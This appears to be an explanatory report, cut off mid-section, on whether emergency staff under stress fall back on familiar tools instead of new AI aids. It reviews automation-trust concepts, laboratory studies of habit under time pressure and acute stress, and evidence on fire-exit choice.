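# Why people revert to familiar tools under stress: complacency, trust and the use of AI in emergencies

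## The question, the terms and the argument to be tested

Emergency services have begun to give their staff AI systems that transcribe calls, map damage or suggest where to send help. Whether staff use these systems during an emergency is a question for human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Planners often expect staff under stress to go back to the tools they know and leave the new system unused. Yet experiments on automation have also found that people rely more on a machine's advice when they are short of time.

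When someone calls the emergency line in Copenhagen to report that a person has collapsed, a dispatcher trained as a nurse or paramedic asks questions and listens for signs of cardiac arrest. Software analyses the conversation as it happens and recalculates every second the probability that the patient's heart has stopped. If the probability passes a set threshold, a prominent alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. The alert comes with no explanation of how the software reached its prediction, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* The dispatcher has little time to decide whether to ignore the alert or act on it by immediately sending an ambulance and a second vehicle with a physician aboard. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested the system on live calls in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital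 Cardiac Arrest*, and dispatchers who saw the alert took about 20 seconds after it appeared to recognise the arrest.

Seattle has had a similar arrangement since December 2023. Beekman (2026) brought it to public attention in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*. Software from the Danish company Corti analyses every medical call and sends the dispatcher a pop-up message when a call looks suited to a nurse's phone line instead of an ambulance. Dispatchers make the final decision and face no penalty for ignoring the messages.

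### Automated aids and what people do with them

An automated aid is a system that advises, alerts or acts for a person who remains responsible for the task. Some automated aids use AI. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes a typical example for emergency call centres, a tool that transcribes calls live and shows the call-taker a written alert when it detects words associated with an emergency. Autopilots and collision alarms are older kinds of automated aid, and much of the research is about them.

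The usual vocabulary for good and bad use of such aids comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Use, in their terms, means that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance: people lean on an aid more than its performance warrants, and as a result they monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect, leaving idle an aid that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse mostly to false alarms, which often arise because designers choose an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the event is. (They add a further term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a job without due regard for the effect on the people doing it.)

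In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See illustrate misuse with pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take control as it crashed their Airbus A320. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefit. Whether an action counts as misuse or disuse depends on how well the aid performs as well as on what the person does. A dispatcher who ignores a false alert has made no mistake, so a count of ignored alerts does not by itself measure disuse.

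Reliance, broadly, means acting on what an aid does or displays. Research on alarms uses a narrower sense that goes back to Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, which separates two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting as the aid directs when it gives an alert or a recommendation, and reliance, in this sense, is taking no action while the aid is silent. A dispatcher complies by sending an ambulance because the alert has appeared, and relies by no longer listening for signs of cardiac arrest because the screen is blank. The two can fail separately. People who meet many false alarms may begin to ignore true ones, whereas people whose aid misses events have reason to keep watching while it is silent.

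Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, objects that the narrow definition overlooks a third possibility, which is that people can check. In Sanchez's farm-vehicle simulator, participants could press a key to verify the collision alarm against another source, and Sanchez counted such a check as non-reliance. This matters for emergency work because a dispatcher may respond to an alert by asking the caller another question, which would not be recorded in a tally of heeded and ignored alerts.

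Trust is a different kind of thing from any of these. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. Beliefs about an aid shape an operator's trust, and trust shapes the intention to use the aid, but the operator can act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Not using an aid is therefore poor evidence of distrust. Similarly, research by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, found that aviators' reports of their own trust were not enough to predict how they used automation. Whether trust matches an aid's actual reliability (its calibration) is a separate question.

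### Stress and lack of time

Acute stress is a short, strong bodily and mental response to threat or demand, while time pressure is only a lack of time. They tend to occur together in an emergency, and people hardly distinguish them in everyday speech, but researchers can produce either without the other in a laboratory.

McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, studied stress without time pressure. Before the main task, about half of their participants took the Trier Social Stress Test, a fifteen-minute procedure that puts people in a situation they cannot control while others evaluate them. The rest took a placebo version. Anxiety scores and cortisol, a stress hormone, rose only among people who took the real test, so the researchers could compare how stressed and calm people treated the same AI advice.

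The distinction affects what an experiment can prove. If people follow a machine more readily when a clock is running, it may be mainly because they have no time to work out their own answer, not because of their state of mind. Such a result would not show whether a frightened person with ten minutes to spare would do the same.

### The argument in four premises

People often argue that we should expect a new AI aid to fail in an emergency. In this report, a "practised method" means the way of doing a task that a person has repeated most, with or without a machine.

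1. Under stress, people fall back on practised methods.
2. A new AI aid is not a practised method.
3. So staff will set it aside in an emergency.
4. Setting it aside does harm, because it would have helped.

Practitioners usually state only parts of this argument. FireRescue1, a trade publication for the fire service, warns that "fires don't pause for us to figure out how to use a tool" and asks for technology that is simple, fast and usable under stress. This is close to the claim about practised methods, but it is advice to designers and does not measure what crews do.

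Survey evidence supports the claim that AI is unfamiliar, at least in US emergency-management offices. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 2025 national study in which AI was the least accessible of eight technologies. Only 11 percent of offices, local and state alike, had an AI resource in house. Local offices serving more than 500,000 residents were over twice as likely to report access as those serving fewer than 50,000. These figures are already becoming dated. In *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026), a RAND podcast about the same research, Jensen says that emergency managers now appear to be experimenting with AI products within the limits their organisations set. Co-author Glen Woodbury adds that many already use AI without recognising it, inside forecasting, mapping and translation tools. An AI component in a mapping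 program that someone uses every day may well be part of a practised method.

The inference that people will set aside an aid because it is unfamiliar is weaker than it looks. It assumes that using the old method means dropping the new aid. That is sometimes true, as when a commander plans on a paper map instead of a screen. But the Copenhagen alert appears while the dispatcher is asking the usual questions, so a dispatcher could fall back entirely on habit and still glance at the screen and act on what it shows.

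Leaving an AI aid unused could do harm if Woodbury's hopeful view of AI is right. In that view, people in an operations centre with adrenaline running attend to the big, noisy events and may miss weaker signals that AI could help to pick out. Staff would then be neglecting the aid just when their own attention had narrowed. But according to FireRescue1, each new thing an incident commander has to monitor draws attention from something else, so setting an aid aside could sometimes be the better choice. Whether it is better depends on how often the aid is right, how much harm its errors do and how well people manage without it, none of which can be judged from stress alone.

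### The rival prediction

Rice and Keller tested people under time pressure and found that they relied more on automation. McGuire and Bernkopf, who report this result, attribute it to people rushing to process information and switching from deliberate to intuitive decisions when time is short. Accepting the machine's answer is quicker than working out one's own. USAARL research on aviators similarly found that compliance rose with mental workload.

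McGuire and Bernkopf expected stress alone to have the same effect. Their 80 participants, mostly active-duty military personnel, predicted the next number in a sequence, saw an AI partner's choice and then gave a final answer. Reliance meant switching to the AI's choice after an initial disagreement. One partner was right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. Stress made no significant difference to reliance overall. Among men who had not been told that correct answers earned money, stressed participants relied less on the better partner than calm ones did. This result is weak evidence because it comes from one subgroup of a sample smaller than the researchers had wanted, but it does not support the idea that stress and haste act alike.

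The rival prediction need not contradict the four premises, because the practised method may itself be automated. Bender et al. (2025) describe the modern flight deck, where the autopilot maintains heading and altitude and a separate flight management system handles navigation and performance. They warn that such equipment can lull pilots into over-reliance and erode their manual flying skills. A study led by the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner, reported by Inside Science, found that pilots who depend too much on cockpit automation can also lose the thinking skills they need when something unexpected happens. For a pilot who always flies on autopilot, falling back on habit means leaving the autopilot on. Under both predictions, we would therefore expect that pilot to rely heavily on a machine in a crisis.

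The two predictions differ only when the practised method is manual and the aid is new. A dispatcher who returns to habit should then ignore the alert, while one who acts in haste should accept it. Even then, the result may depend on the kind of aid. An alert appears without any effort from the user, but someone has to open a mapping program, find the right layer and interpret it. A hurried commander might therefore follow the alert and leave the program closed, which would support both predictions.

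### What would count as evidence of reversion

Reversion is a shift towards the practised method under stress, measured against what the same kind of person does when calm, so a single observation cannot establish it. Suppose that dispatchers heed 30 percent of an aid's alerts on their most stressful calls. If they heed 70 percent on quiet calls, something about the stressful calls has cut use by 40 percentage points, and reversion is one possible explanation. If they also heed 30 percent on quiet calls, there is no reversion to explain, because their reason for ignoring the other alerts, good or bad, also applies when they are calm.

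People have many reasons to avoid AI even when they are not under stress. Emergency managers in the workshops for *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* were wary of opaque systems and bias, and the paper's case studies add concerns about accuracy and over-reliance. According to Route Fifty's *The tech first responders really want* (2021), responders tend to use the same devices and applications for major events as for day-to-day incidents. If nobody uses an AI tool on ordinary shifts, responders probably won't use it in a disaster either, and anyone who sees only the disaster will think they have reverted to familiar tools.

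Planning doctrine reflects the same continuity. The North Carolina Department of Public Safety describes a US scale for how often agencies use communications systems that connect them to one another, from planned events such as sports matches up to daily use throughout a region. The scale does not include a theory of stress, and favoring daily use makes sense whether or not people revert to familiar tools under stress.

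A fair comparison also requires the aid to work equally well in calm and stressful conditions. Jensen and colleagues found that most AI products for emergency management need a continuous internet connection, which a disaster can cut. Staff who return to radio and paper because the network is down have not reverted in the psychological sense, and neither have staff who do so because they have noticed that the aid gives worse advice in a crisis than on a routine day. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to a stressful or a calm condition and give both groups the same aid, as McGuire and Bernkopf did. Field records can help if they cover both quiet and stressful work.

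Testing for harm requires a different comparison, between outcomes with the aid and outcomes without it. The Copenhagen trial did this by comparing calls where dispatchers saw the alert with calls where the system suppressed it. It can therefore show whether alerts helped, but not whether stress changed how dispatchers responded to them.

Seattle could in principle supply the missing evidence. Its prompts concern callers with low-level problems, and the Fire Department says they have increased calls sent to the nurse line by 32 percent, so dispatchers evidently follow some of them. The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, said in 2025 that the next step was to turn the system on for more serious calls. If the same dispatchers then followed good prompts less often on those calls, that would be a sign of reversion, though the seriousness of a call is only a rough measure of a dispatcher's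 stress. When Beekman asked how the AI affects outcomes for callers, the department had no measures to share.

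## Do stress and time pressure return people to practised methods?

Psychologists began running experiments related to the idea that people under stress fall back on practised methods in the 1940s. Much of the early work made little distinction between haste, fear, fatigue and being watched. Newer experiments separate time pressure from acute stress, and the evidence that people fall back on practised methods is much stronger for time pressure.

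### Learned solutions and dominant responses

In *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring out a given amount of water with three jars of different sizes. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, a person can get 100 units by filling the largest jar, then pouring off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). Luchins set several puzzles in a row that could be solved this way, then some that also had a much shorter solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the long method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is easier to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. Most people who had done the practice puzzles kept using the long method, while people who had skipped them nearly always found the short one.

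Luchins's participants stuck to a routine without needing to be put under stress, so his result is not reversion in the sense used here, which requires a difference between stressed and calm people. Emory Cowen came closer to showing reversion in 1952, when he gave jar puzzles to people under different amounts of psychological stress. Those under more stress solved them more rigidly.

Sticking to a method is also different from going back to one. In *Regression Under Stress to First Learned Behavior* (1959), Barthol and Ku tested whether people go back. They taught people two ways of tying the same knot, varied which way came first, and later asked them to tie it. People under stress tended to use the way they had learned first. The study was small, and the first method someone learns need not be the one they have practised most. Barthol and Ku's result suggests that a paramedic who trained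 on paper forms and has since spent ten years using a tablet would reach for paper in a crisis, whereas the premise that people return to practised methods predicts the tablet.

The usual explanation for such findings came from the learning theory of Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence. In a simplified version, the tendency to make a response equals the strength of the habit multiplied by the person's level of arousal. If the tendency is 3 for a familiar response and 2 for a new one, doubling the arousal raises them to 6 and 4, which increases the difference in favour of the familiar (or "dominant") response. Robert Zajonc used this idea in *Social Facilitation* (1965) to explain why an audience helps people with tasks they know well and hinders them with tasks they are still learning.

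In 1966, Zajonc and Sales used made-up words to test the theory that arousal strengthens a person's dominant response. Participants said some of the words aloud many times and others only once or twice, then tried to identify words that flashed past too quickly to read. On the trials that mattered, no word was shown, so participants had to guess. Those with an audience guessed the most practised words more often than those who were alone. This is good evidence that arousal can favour whatever someone has repeated most, though guessing words in front of an audience is very different from managing an emergency. The theory applies whether the dominant response is right or wrong, and whether or not it involves a machine.

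### Threat in organisations, and two disasters

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton extended the idea from individuals to groups and organisations in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They argued that under threat, people take in less information and control moves towards the top. Both changes make an organisation more likely to do what it already does well. They expected this to help when the threat is familiar and to do harm when conditions have changed too much for the old response to fit.

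Their paper presents a theory based on a review of earlier studies, many of them about individuals, so it is weaker evidence about organisations than its wide use might suggest. It does point to a reason people return to old tools that has little to do with habit. If a chief who is worried about a large fire takes personal control and orders everyone onto the radio, the dispatchers who stop using a new program are following an instruction.

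The organisational theorist Karl Weick applied similar ideas to the 1977 Tenerife disaster. Two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway, killing 583 people, after the captain of the KLM aircraft began his take-off without clearance. Weick argued in *The Vulnerable System* (1990) that the captain had reverted under stress to a more familiar routine. He was KLM's head of flight training and had spent a lot of time in simulators, where an instructor plays the controller and crews seldom have to wait for permission to take off.

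This explanation is plausible, but nobody can test it. The KLM crew were also close to the legal limit on their working hours, the weather was getting worse, and two radio messages that might have stopped the take-off blocked each other. A captain who was in a hurry and had misunderstood the controller might have done the same thing even if he had never used a simulator.

Weick's other well-known case is the Mann Gulch fire of 1949, which killed thirteen firefighters in Montana. As the fire closed in, the foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit a second fire in the grass in front of him, lay down in the ashes and called his men to join him, but none did. Some had also kept their heavy tools after he told the crew to drop them. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993), Weick described a crew that could no longer make sense of events or their own roles. In *Drop Your Tools* (1996), he suggested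 several reasons why firefighters keep their tools, including that people under pressure hold on to what they have learned most thoroughly.

Again, there are other explanations. The men may not have heard Dodge over the fire, or may have thought he had gone mad. Running also had some chance of working, since two of the men who ran reached the top of the ridge and lived. Dodge himself is a counterexample, because he was in as much danger as anyone and did something he had apparently never practised. We should treat both of Weick's accounts as interpretations of single cases. They show what reversion might look like, but we can't compare what happened with how the same crew would have acted when calm.

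### Relapse when time is short

Time pressure is easier to study because an experimenter can set a deadline. In *Behavioral routines in decision making*, Betsch et al. (1998) had people play a trucking game in which they repeatedly chose between routes until one choice became routine. In the last round, the researchers changed the situation so that the routine was no longer a good choice, and put some players under time pressure. Those players were much more likely to stay with the routine. When the researchers presented the task in an unfamiliar way, people deliberated longer and departed from the routine more often.

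Time pressure can return people to a routine even after they have decided to abandon it. Betsch, Haberstroh and colleagues (2004) studied these relapse errors in *Oops, I did it again*. Their participants had decided to drop the routine before the clock started, so a lack of time to work out that it had become a bad choice would not explain their relapses, although it might explain why the hurried players kept to the old route. Participants still picked the routine in over 70 percent of choices under severe time pressure and over 30 percent under mild time pressure. (The mild-pressure figure is approximate because published summaries of the paper disagree about it.) Relapses occurred with weak routines as well as strong ones, and even when people's earnings depended on how well they did.

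This is probably the most direct support for the premise. It shows that a firm intention to use a new method is not enough when people have very little time to act on it. Christian Poth, a psychologist at Bielefeld, draws a similar conclusion in Bielefeld University's *Kurzzeitig macht Zeitdruck uns zu Zombies* ("Time pressure briefly turns us into zombies", 2022), explaining that people in a hurry briefly lose control of actions they have already prepared. But in his account, the distraction comes from their surroundings and need not involve an old habit, so it might be a bright alert on a dispatcher's screen.

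Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, trained people to press a particular key for each of four symbols, then swapped the correct keys for two of them. One group had practised the original pairs about 4,000 times over four days, and another only about 40 times. According to a later paper, *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, the heavily trained group pressed the old keys more often than the other group when they had little time to respond. The difference disappeared when people had more than 600 milliseconds.

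Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, found much the same with a different task. Over six days, 28 people completed 1,440 training trials in which they learned whether to phone or cycle to each of four organisations. The researchers then reversed the correct answer for two of the organisations and had people respond on a beep, which left them between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare. With less than half a second, people were right on about 89 percent of the unchanged trials but only 64 percent of the reversed ones. The share of old responses was 19 percentage points lower when people had 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, and about 27 points lower when they had 0.8 to 1.1 seconds. More time than that made little difference.

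Rafei and colleagues gave another 29 people the same training, but then tested whether they could withhold a response to organisations whose reward had lost its value, rather than switch to a new one. Even with under half a second to prepare, participants held back on about 83 percent of those trials, and extra time did not improve on this. However, people in a great hurry also failed to respond when they should have. After correcting for that, the researchers found that extra time did help, but far less than in the switching test. Leaving a practised method for a new tool is more like switching than stopping, so the switching result is more relevant here.

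Even under a tight deadline, people can sometimes hold back a habit. In Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, 60 people had 600 milliseconds to press a key matching the position of a target on the screen. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a hidden, repeating sequence of twelve positions, which people learned mostly without noticing. Sometimes two targets appeared together, and participants chose between them knowing which positions were more likely to bring a reward. They used the habit when the sequence led to the better target and held it back, though not perfectly, when it led to the worse one. Their choices were best explained by a model in which the habit's influence changed with the situation.

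### From milliseconds to minutes

A 70 percent relapse rate in a laboratory does not mean that 70 percent of commanders will abandon a new planning tool. In the key-press experiments, people overcame most of the old response within about a second, while an emergency call lasts minutes and a flood lasts days. A commander who reaches for the paper map by reflex has plenty of time to put it down again.

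The experiments are more informative about the small, fast actions in an emergency, such as a driver braking or a pilot moving a lever. A call-taker, for example, might click the button that used to send an ambulance but now opens a menu. Such slips can matter a great deal when the action is hard to undo. A software update could cause them by moving a control that staff have pressed thousands of times.

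The results can also apply, less directly, to longer decisions. People seem to revert to the old response because it is ready sooner, so the outcome may depend on whether the deadline leaves enough time for the new one. For a key press, the new response needs about half a second. Suppose that querying an AI planning tool and making sense of its answer takes four minutes, while the old checklist takes one. A commander who has to give orders within two minutes will use the checklist every time, however calm. This is an extrapolation, and the process differs from a relapse error because the commander may be choosing deliberately. But the practical result is the same, and it does not depend on a theory of how threat affects the brain.

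Practice could help in both cases because it makes the new response faster to prepare. The 4,000 trials in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment give a rough idea of how much repetition a laboratory habit can involve. Few emergency services could offer nearly that much practice on a tool they use only in disasters.

### Acute stress without a deadline

Researchers who study acute stress usually define a habit more strictly than people do in conversation, as an action that a situation triggers whether or not the person still wants the result. A goal-directed action depends on wanting the result. To tell the two apart, researchers use an outcome-devaluation test, making the result less attractive and seeing whether the person carries on.

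Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf used a version of the test with food in two influential experiments, published in 2009 and 2010. In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) repeated both experiments as closely as they could. The test has three steps.

1. Participants sit at a screen with thin tubes between their lips and choose between pairs of symbols. In one pair, the better symbol often brings a sip of chocolate milk. In another pair, the better symbol often brings orange juice. They make 225 choices in about half an hour, including some for plain water, and learn which symbols to pick.
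2. They then eat either chocolate pudding or oranges until they are full. Someone full of chocolate pudding should no longer much want chocolate milk.
3. They choose between the symbols again, but the milk and juice no longer come, so they have to go by what they learned earlier. A person who is acting towards a goal should now pick the chocolate symbol less often and the orange one about as often as before. A person acting out of habit should keep picking both.

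The experimenters stressed some participants by having them hold a hand in ice-cold water for up to three minutes while someone watched, filmed and criticised them. Others put a hand in lukewarm water with nobody watching. The stress came before the learning in the 2009 experiment and after the meal in the 2010 experiment. In both, Schwabe and Wolf reported that calm participants cut back on the food they were full of, while stressed participants kept choosing it.

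This result became the standard evidence that stress makes behaviour habitual, but the effect appeared only in the first few trials of the final step, before people had noticed that the drinks had stopped coming.

Smeets and colleagues published their plans before collecting any data, obtained the original materials from Schwabe and used larger samples, with 80 people in one experiment and 95 in the other. The cold water raised cortisol, blood pressure and ratings of stress, but stressed and calm participants then made much the same choices. On the most important statistical comparison, the data strongly favoured no difference.

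The calm participants did not behave as expected either. They showed no clear preference for the food they still wanted over the one they had just eaten their fill of. In the first experiment, this may have been because the meal put people off both drinks about equally. In the second, people did rate the drink that matched their meal as less pleasant, but the calm group still showed no clear preference for the other one. Without goal-directed behaviour in the calm group, the experiments could not show whether stress reduces it. Smeets and colleagues accept that they could not properly test for the shift, so the results do not show that the theory failed.

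The replications therefore count mainly against the test, but this is still a problem for the original claim, which rests on the same test. Only 20 to 25 percent of the people whom Smeets and colleagues screened met the entry conditions, which included liking all the foods. Devaluing food in the laboratory is also difficult in general, because experimenters cannot force people to eat, some participants are embarrassed to eat a lot, and others are unsure what their goal is supposed to be. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) argues that such flaws can make goal-directed choices look like habits.

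*No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did not use food. Its 129 participants first learned to turn the screen blue or orange by pressing a left or right key. The correct key depended on whether a picture showed something natural or artificial. About half of the participants then went through a stressful procedure, either a mock job interview with mental arithmetic or arithmetic with a foot in ice water. Everyone then did 784 trials in which one key for each picture earned money or prevented a loss. Finally, with no money at stake, participants went back to producing colours on request, which sometimes required the key they had just practised and sometimes the other one.

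People were slower and made more mistakes when the drilled response conflicted with the colour they were trying to produce, as expected if it had become a habit. But stressed and calm participants showed about the same interference, and about the same tendency to press the drilled key when they could choose freely. The data favoured no difference by about five to one. This negative result is more informative than that of Smeets and colleagues, because the calm group behaved as expected and the experiment was probably large enough to detect even a small effect.

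It is still an imperfect model of an emergency, because the participants were healthy people between 18 and 30 who formed their habits after the stressful procedure. Emergency staff build up their routines over years of mostly ordinary shifts before they face the stress. Lemmens, Quaedflieg and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the effect of stress on the flexible updating of avoidance responses*, used this more realistic order. They trained students to press the space bar when a red dot appeared, to avoid hearing a loud scream, and to leave it alone when the dot was green. They then put some of the students under stress, and afterwards swapped the meanings of the dots without warning. Stressed participants adjusted their responses as well as calm participants did. If anything, the stressed group's expectations about which dot would bring the scream matched the new arrangement better. The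 study had only 61 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

### Who might be affected, and what the original researchers found next

Perhaps stress makes only some people more habitual. In earlier work by Smeets's group, the shift to habit appeared only in people whose cortisol rose strongly. Other researchers found it only in people with low working-memory capacity, who could hold less information in mind at once. One group found it only when acute stress came on top of long-term stress.

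Explanations like these are reasonable, but they make a theory harder to refute, since an effect nearly always appears in some subgroup. Zwosta and colleagues checked some of them. They still found no effect when they limited the stressed group to participants whose cortisol had clearly risen, and long-term stress made no difference either. They did not measure working memory, so that explanation remains untested, and it is the most relevant to emergency work. An incident commander who is listening to two radio channels and keeping track of several crews has little working memory to spare, whatever their usual capacity. Zwosta and colleagues suggest that stress might give habits more influence when something else is also straining people's ability to pursue a goal.

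The original researchers have since reported different results. Wolf co-authored a 2022 experiment that used an unpleasant taste, a stronger way of putting people off a food, and found no increase in habitual behaviour after stress. Schwabe's group has continued to find an effect. In *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* (Meier, Staresina and colleagues, 2022), 58 people traded cards with aliens in a computer game after a mock job interview or a calm alternative. Three times during the game, the researchers made one kind of card temporarily worthless. By the third time, stressed participants chose the alien who gave the worthless card more often than calm participants did, at least when that card had been the more valuable kind. Recordings of brain activity suggested that stressed people represented the results of their choices more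 weakly and the choices themselves more strongly.

This is the best recent evidence on the side of Schwabe and Wolf. It came out before the 2023 replications, so it is not a reply to them, but it uses points instead of food and so avoids the problems of a heavy meal. Oddly, though, the difference in behaviour appeared late in the task, and by the end the stressed group's cortisol had already fallen back to the calm group's level. If stress did cause the difference, it may have changed how people learned during the task rather than made them fall back on something they had learned before. That would be a reason to worry about training people under stress, but it would not tell us much about whether experienced staff go back to old tools.

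Smeets and colleagues also raise the possibility that stress changes what people want. Someone under stress may care more about an immediate goal and less about a distant one. A duty officer who stops entering data into a new system during a flood may be doing so deliberately, because getting the next boat out matters more than having a better map in an hour. This would look like reversion to an observer, but more practice with the system might do little to change it.

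### Experts who rely on what they know

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents, going through their decisions one by one. The commanders seldom compared options. In most cases they recognised the kind of situation they were in and thought of a suitable action almost at once. This research led Klein to a very different view of falling back on practised methods from that of planners, who often talk about it as if it were a failure.

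In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, experts who recognise a situation also know what to look out for, what to expect next and what usually works. They imagine carrying out the first plausible action, go ahead if it seems likely to work, and adjust it or think of another if it has a flaw. The method is fast because they don't score alternatives against one another. Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, give the example of crews inside a burning building who notice signs of extreme heat and get out without consciously analysing how the fire is developing, which could fatally delay them.

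The evidence for the model comes largely from interviews after the event, when people may remember their decisions as tidier than they were, but the model fits what we know about skill in other fields. If experts decide by recognition in routine work as well as under stress, then a commander who ignores a new tool at a major fire and relies on recognition has not reverted to an older method. Kern and colleagues argue that front-line commanders have made little use of many digital support systems, partly because the designers expected users to gather information, compare options and then choose. Such a system would poorly suit a commander who decides by recognition, even in routine work.

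Recognition can also go badly wrong when an unfamiliar danger looks like a familiar one. In 2013 firefighters in West, Texas, arrived at a burning fertiliser depot. It looked like an ordinary building fire, so they began the normal routine of attacking the flames. The ammonium nitrate stored there exploded and killed several of them. Kern and colleagues warn against judging the crew with hindsight, because the firefighters had little time to assess the hazard and did what their experience favoured. An automated aid might help most in this kind of case, by warning that a fire is not what it seems. But the warning would have to arrive early and be convincing enough to interrupt a routine that seemed to the crew to be working.

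### How far the first premise holds

The premise that people fall back on practised methods under stress has good experimental support if "stress" means having too little time. The support is strongest when people have to switch from a well-drilled action to a new one in about a second or less. On present evidence, I would not expect fear or strain to cause a general return to old methods in people who still have time to think. McGuire and Bernkopf's finding that stress alone made no overall difference to how much people relied on an AI partner is consistent with this.

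Planners may therefore learn more by comparing how long a new aid takes to use with how long the routine it is meant to replace takes than by asking how frightened the staff will be. However, the evidence on time pressure comes mostly from experiments in which people press keys. Tasks such as choosing an exit in a fire, or planning missile strikes against the clock in a laboratory, are closer to the pace of decisions in an emergency.

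## Familiar exits and unfamiliar guides in fires and alarms

When a fire alarm sounds in a public building, people have to choose a way out within seconds or minutes. Researchers have recorded these choices in fires, false alarms, drills and experiments, so exit choice is probably the best-measured case of people preferring the familiar in an emergency. The people studied were mostly customers, guests and students, and they were choosing doors rather than tools. But someone choosing a tool similarly has to decide between what they know and something that might be better.

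### Why people leave by the door they know

In the 1980s the psychologist Jonathan Sime proposed the affiliative model, in which people under threat move towards familiar places and towards people they are close to, even if another exit is nearer. Building designers, by contrast, have often assumed that people will head for the nearest exit. Sime offered the model partly as an alternative to the popular belief that people in fires panic.

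Some of Sime's evidence came from Summerland, a leisure complex on the Isle of Man where a fire killed 50 people in 1973. *Fire alarm in a public building* (Benthorn and Frantzich, 1996) gives figures for one of its bars, which people left before the fire reached it. Of the 60 guests, 37 left through the entrance they had come in by and 23 used the emergency exit. Of the 15 staff, 14 used the emergency exit, which staff had come in by.

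The comparison is useful because guests and staff were leaving the same room. If the entrance had been the better way out, staff should have used it too. However, staff may have been standing nearer to the emergency exit, and more than a third of the guests left by a door they had not entered through.

Customers and staff also took different routes out of a burning Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979. Customers normally used one of the store's two staircases to reach the restaurant, and 71 percent of them escaped that way. No customers used the other staircase, which was only for evacuation, but 41 percent of the staff did.

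Staff can also stick to their usual route. Benthorn and Frantzich describe a nursing-home fire in which staff led 85 patients down the staircase that everyone normally used, although three others were available. The doors to those three had alarms. Staff may have avoided them because they were unfamiliar, but also because they had learned on ordinary shifts not to open those doors.

None of these cases shows that fire strengthened the preference for a known route. Guests who come in through a main entrance probably also leave through it when there is no fire.

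### The IKEA experiment

Benthorn and Frantzich tested how to overcome the preference at an IKEA store in Helsingborg, Sweden. They recruited 64 customers aged 16 to 75, telling them only that the study was about public-address messages. One at a time, the customers stood at a set point in the store wearing wireless headphones. The researchers told them to act on whatever they heard. A bell rang for ten seconds. After ten seconds of silence, a recorded voice asked them to leave the building by an exit or emergency exit.

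Customers could see both the ordinary exit past the checkouts and an emergency exit. The two exits were about equally far from one starting point, but from the other the checkout exit was about twice as far away as the emergency exit. The researchers kept the emergency door shut for about half the customers and open for the rest, who could see outside through it.

| Distance to the checkout exit | Emergency door | Chose the checkout exit | Chose the emergency exit |
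|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | Shut | 13 | 2 |
| About the same | Open | 9 | 7 |
| About twice as far | Shut | 10 | 7 |
| About twice as far | Open | 1 | 15 |

Opening the emergency exit door raised the share of people choosing that exit from 13 percent to a little over 40 percent. Doubling the distance to the checkout exit had a similar effect, and doing both raised the share to 94 percent.

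Benthorn and Frantzich explain this as a trade-off. People favour the familiar exit when the distances are equal, but as it gets farther away, they eventually become equally likely to choose either. With the emergency door shut, customers still slightly favoured the familiar exit when it was twice as far away, whereas with the door open, they were almost evenly split at equal distances. So familiarity mattered a good deal, but people weighed it against distance and whether they could see that the other door led outside. The groups were small, though, and the pattern would be less clear if two or three people in each had chosen differently.

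The experiment also involved little stress. The voice blamed a technical failure, and only 12 of the 64 customers at first thought the bell was a fire alarm. Nearly a third did not react until a researcher prompted them. There was no comparison group of customers leaving after an ordinary visit, so we cannot tell whether the alarm made the checkout exit more attractive. The checkouts lay ahead on the normal route through the store, and some people may simply have kept walking. When the researchers asked customers why they had chosen an exit, many seemed surprised by the question and then said that the exit was close.

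### Drills and false alarms in a library

Tong, Bode and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring occupant exit choices during fire drills and false alarm evacuations*, came closer to comparing people who felt safe with people who might not have. They used security-camera footage of two drills and two false alarms in 2019 at a university library in Auckland, New Zealand. It showed 497 exit choices, about half from each kind of event. In the false alarms, people had little way of knowing there was no fire. The drills were unannounced, but staff in high-visibility jackets came in beforehand to set off a smoke detector, so some people may have guessed it was a drill.

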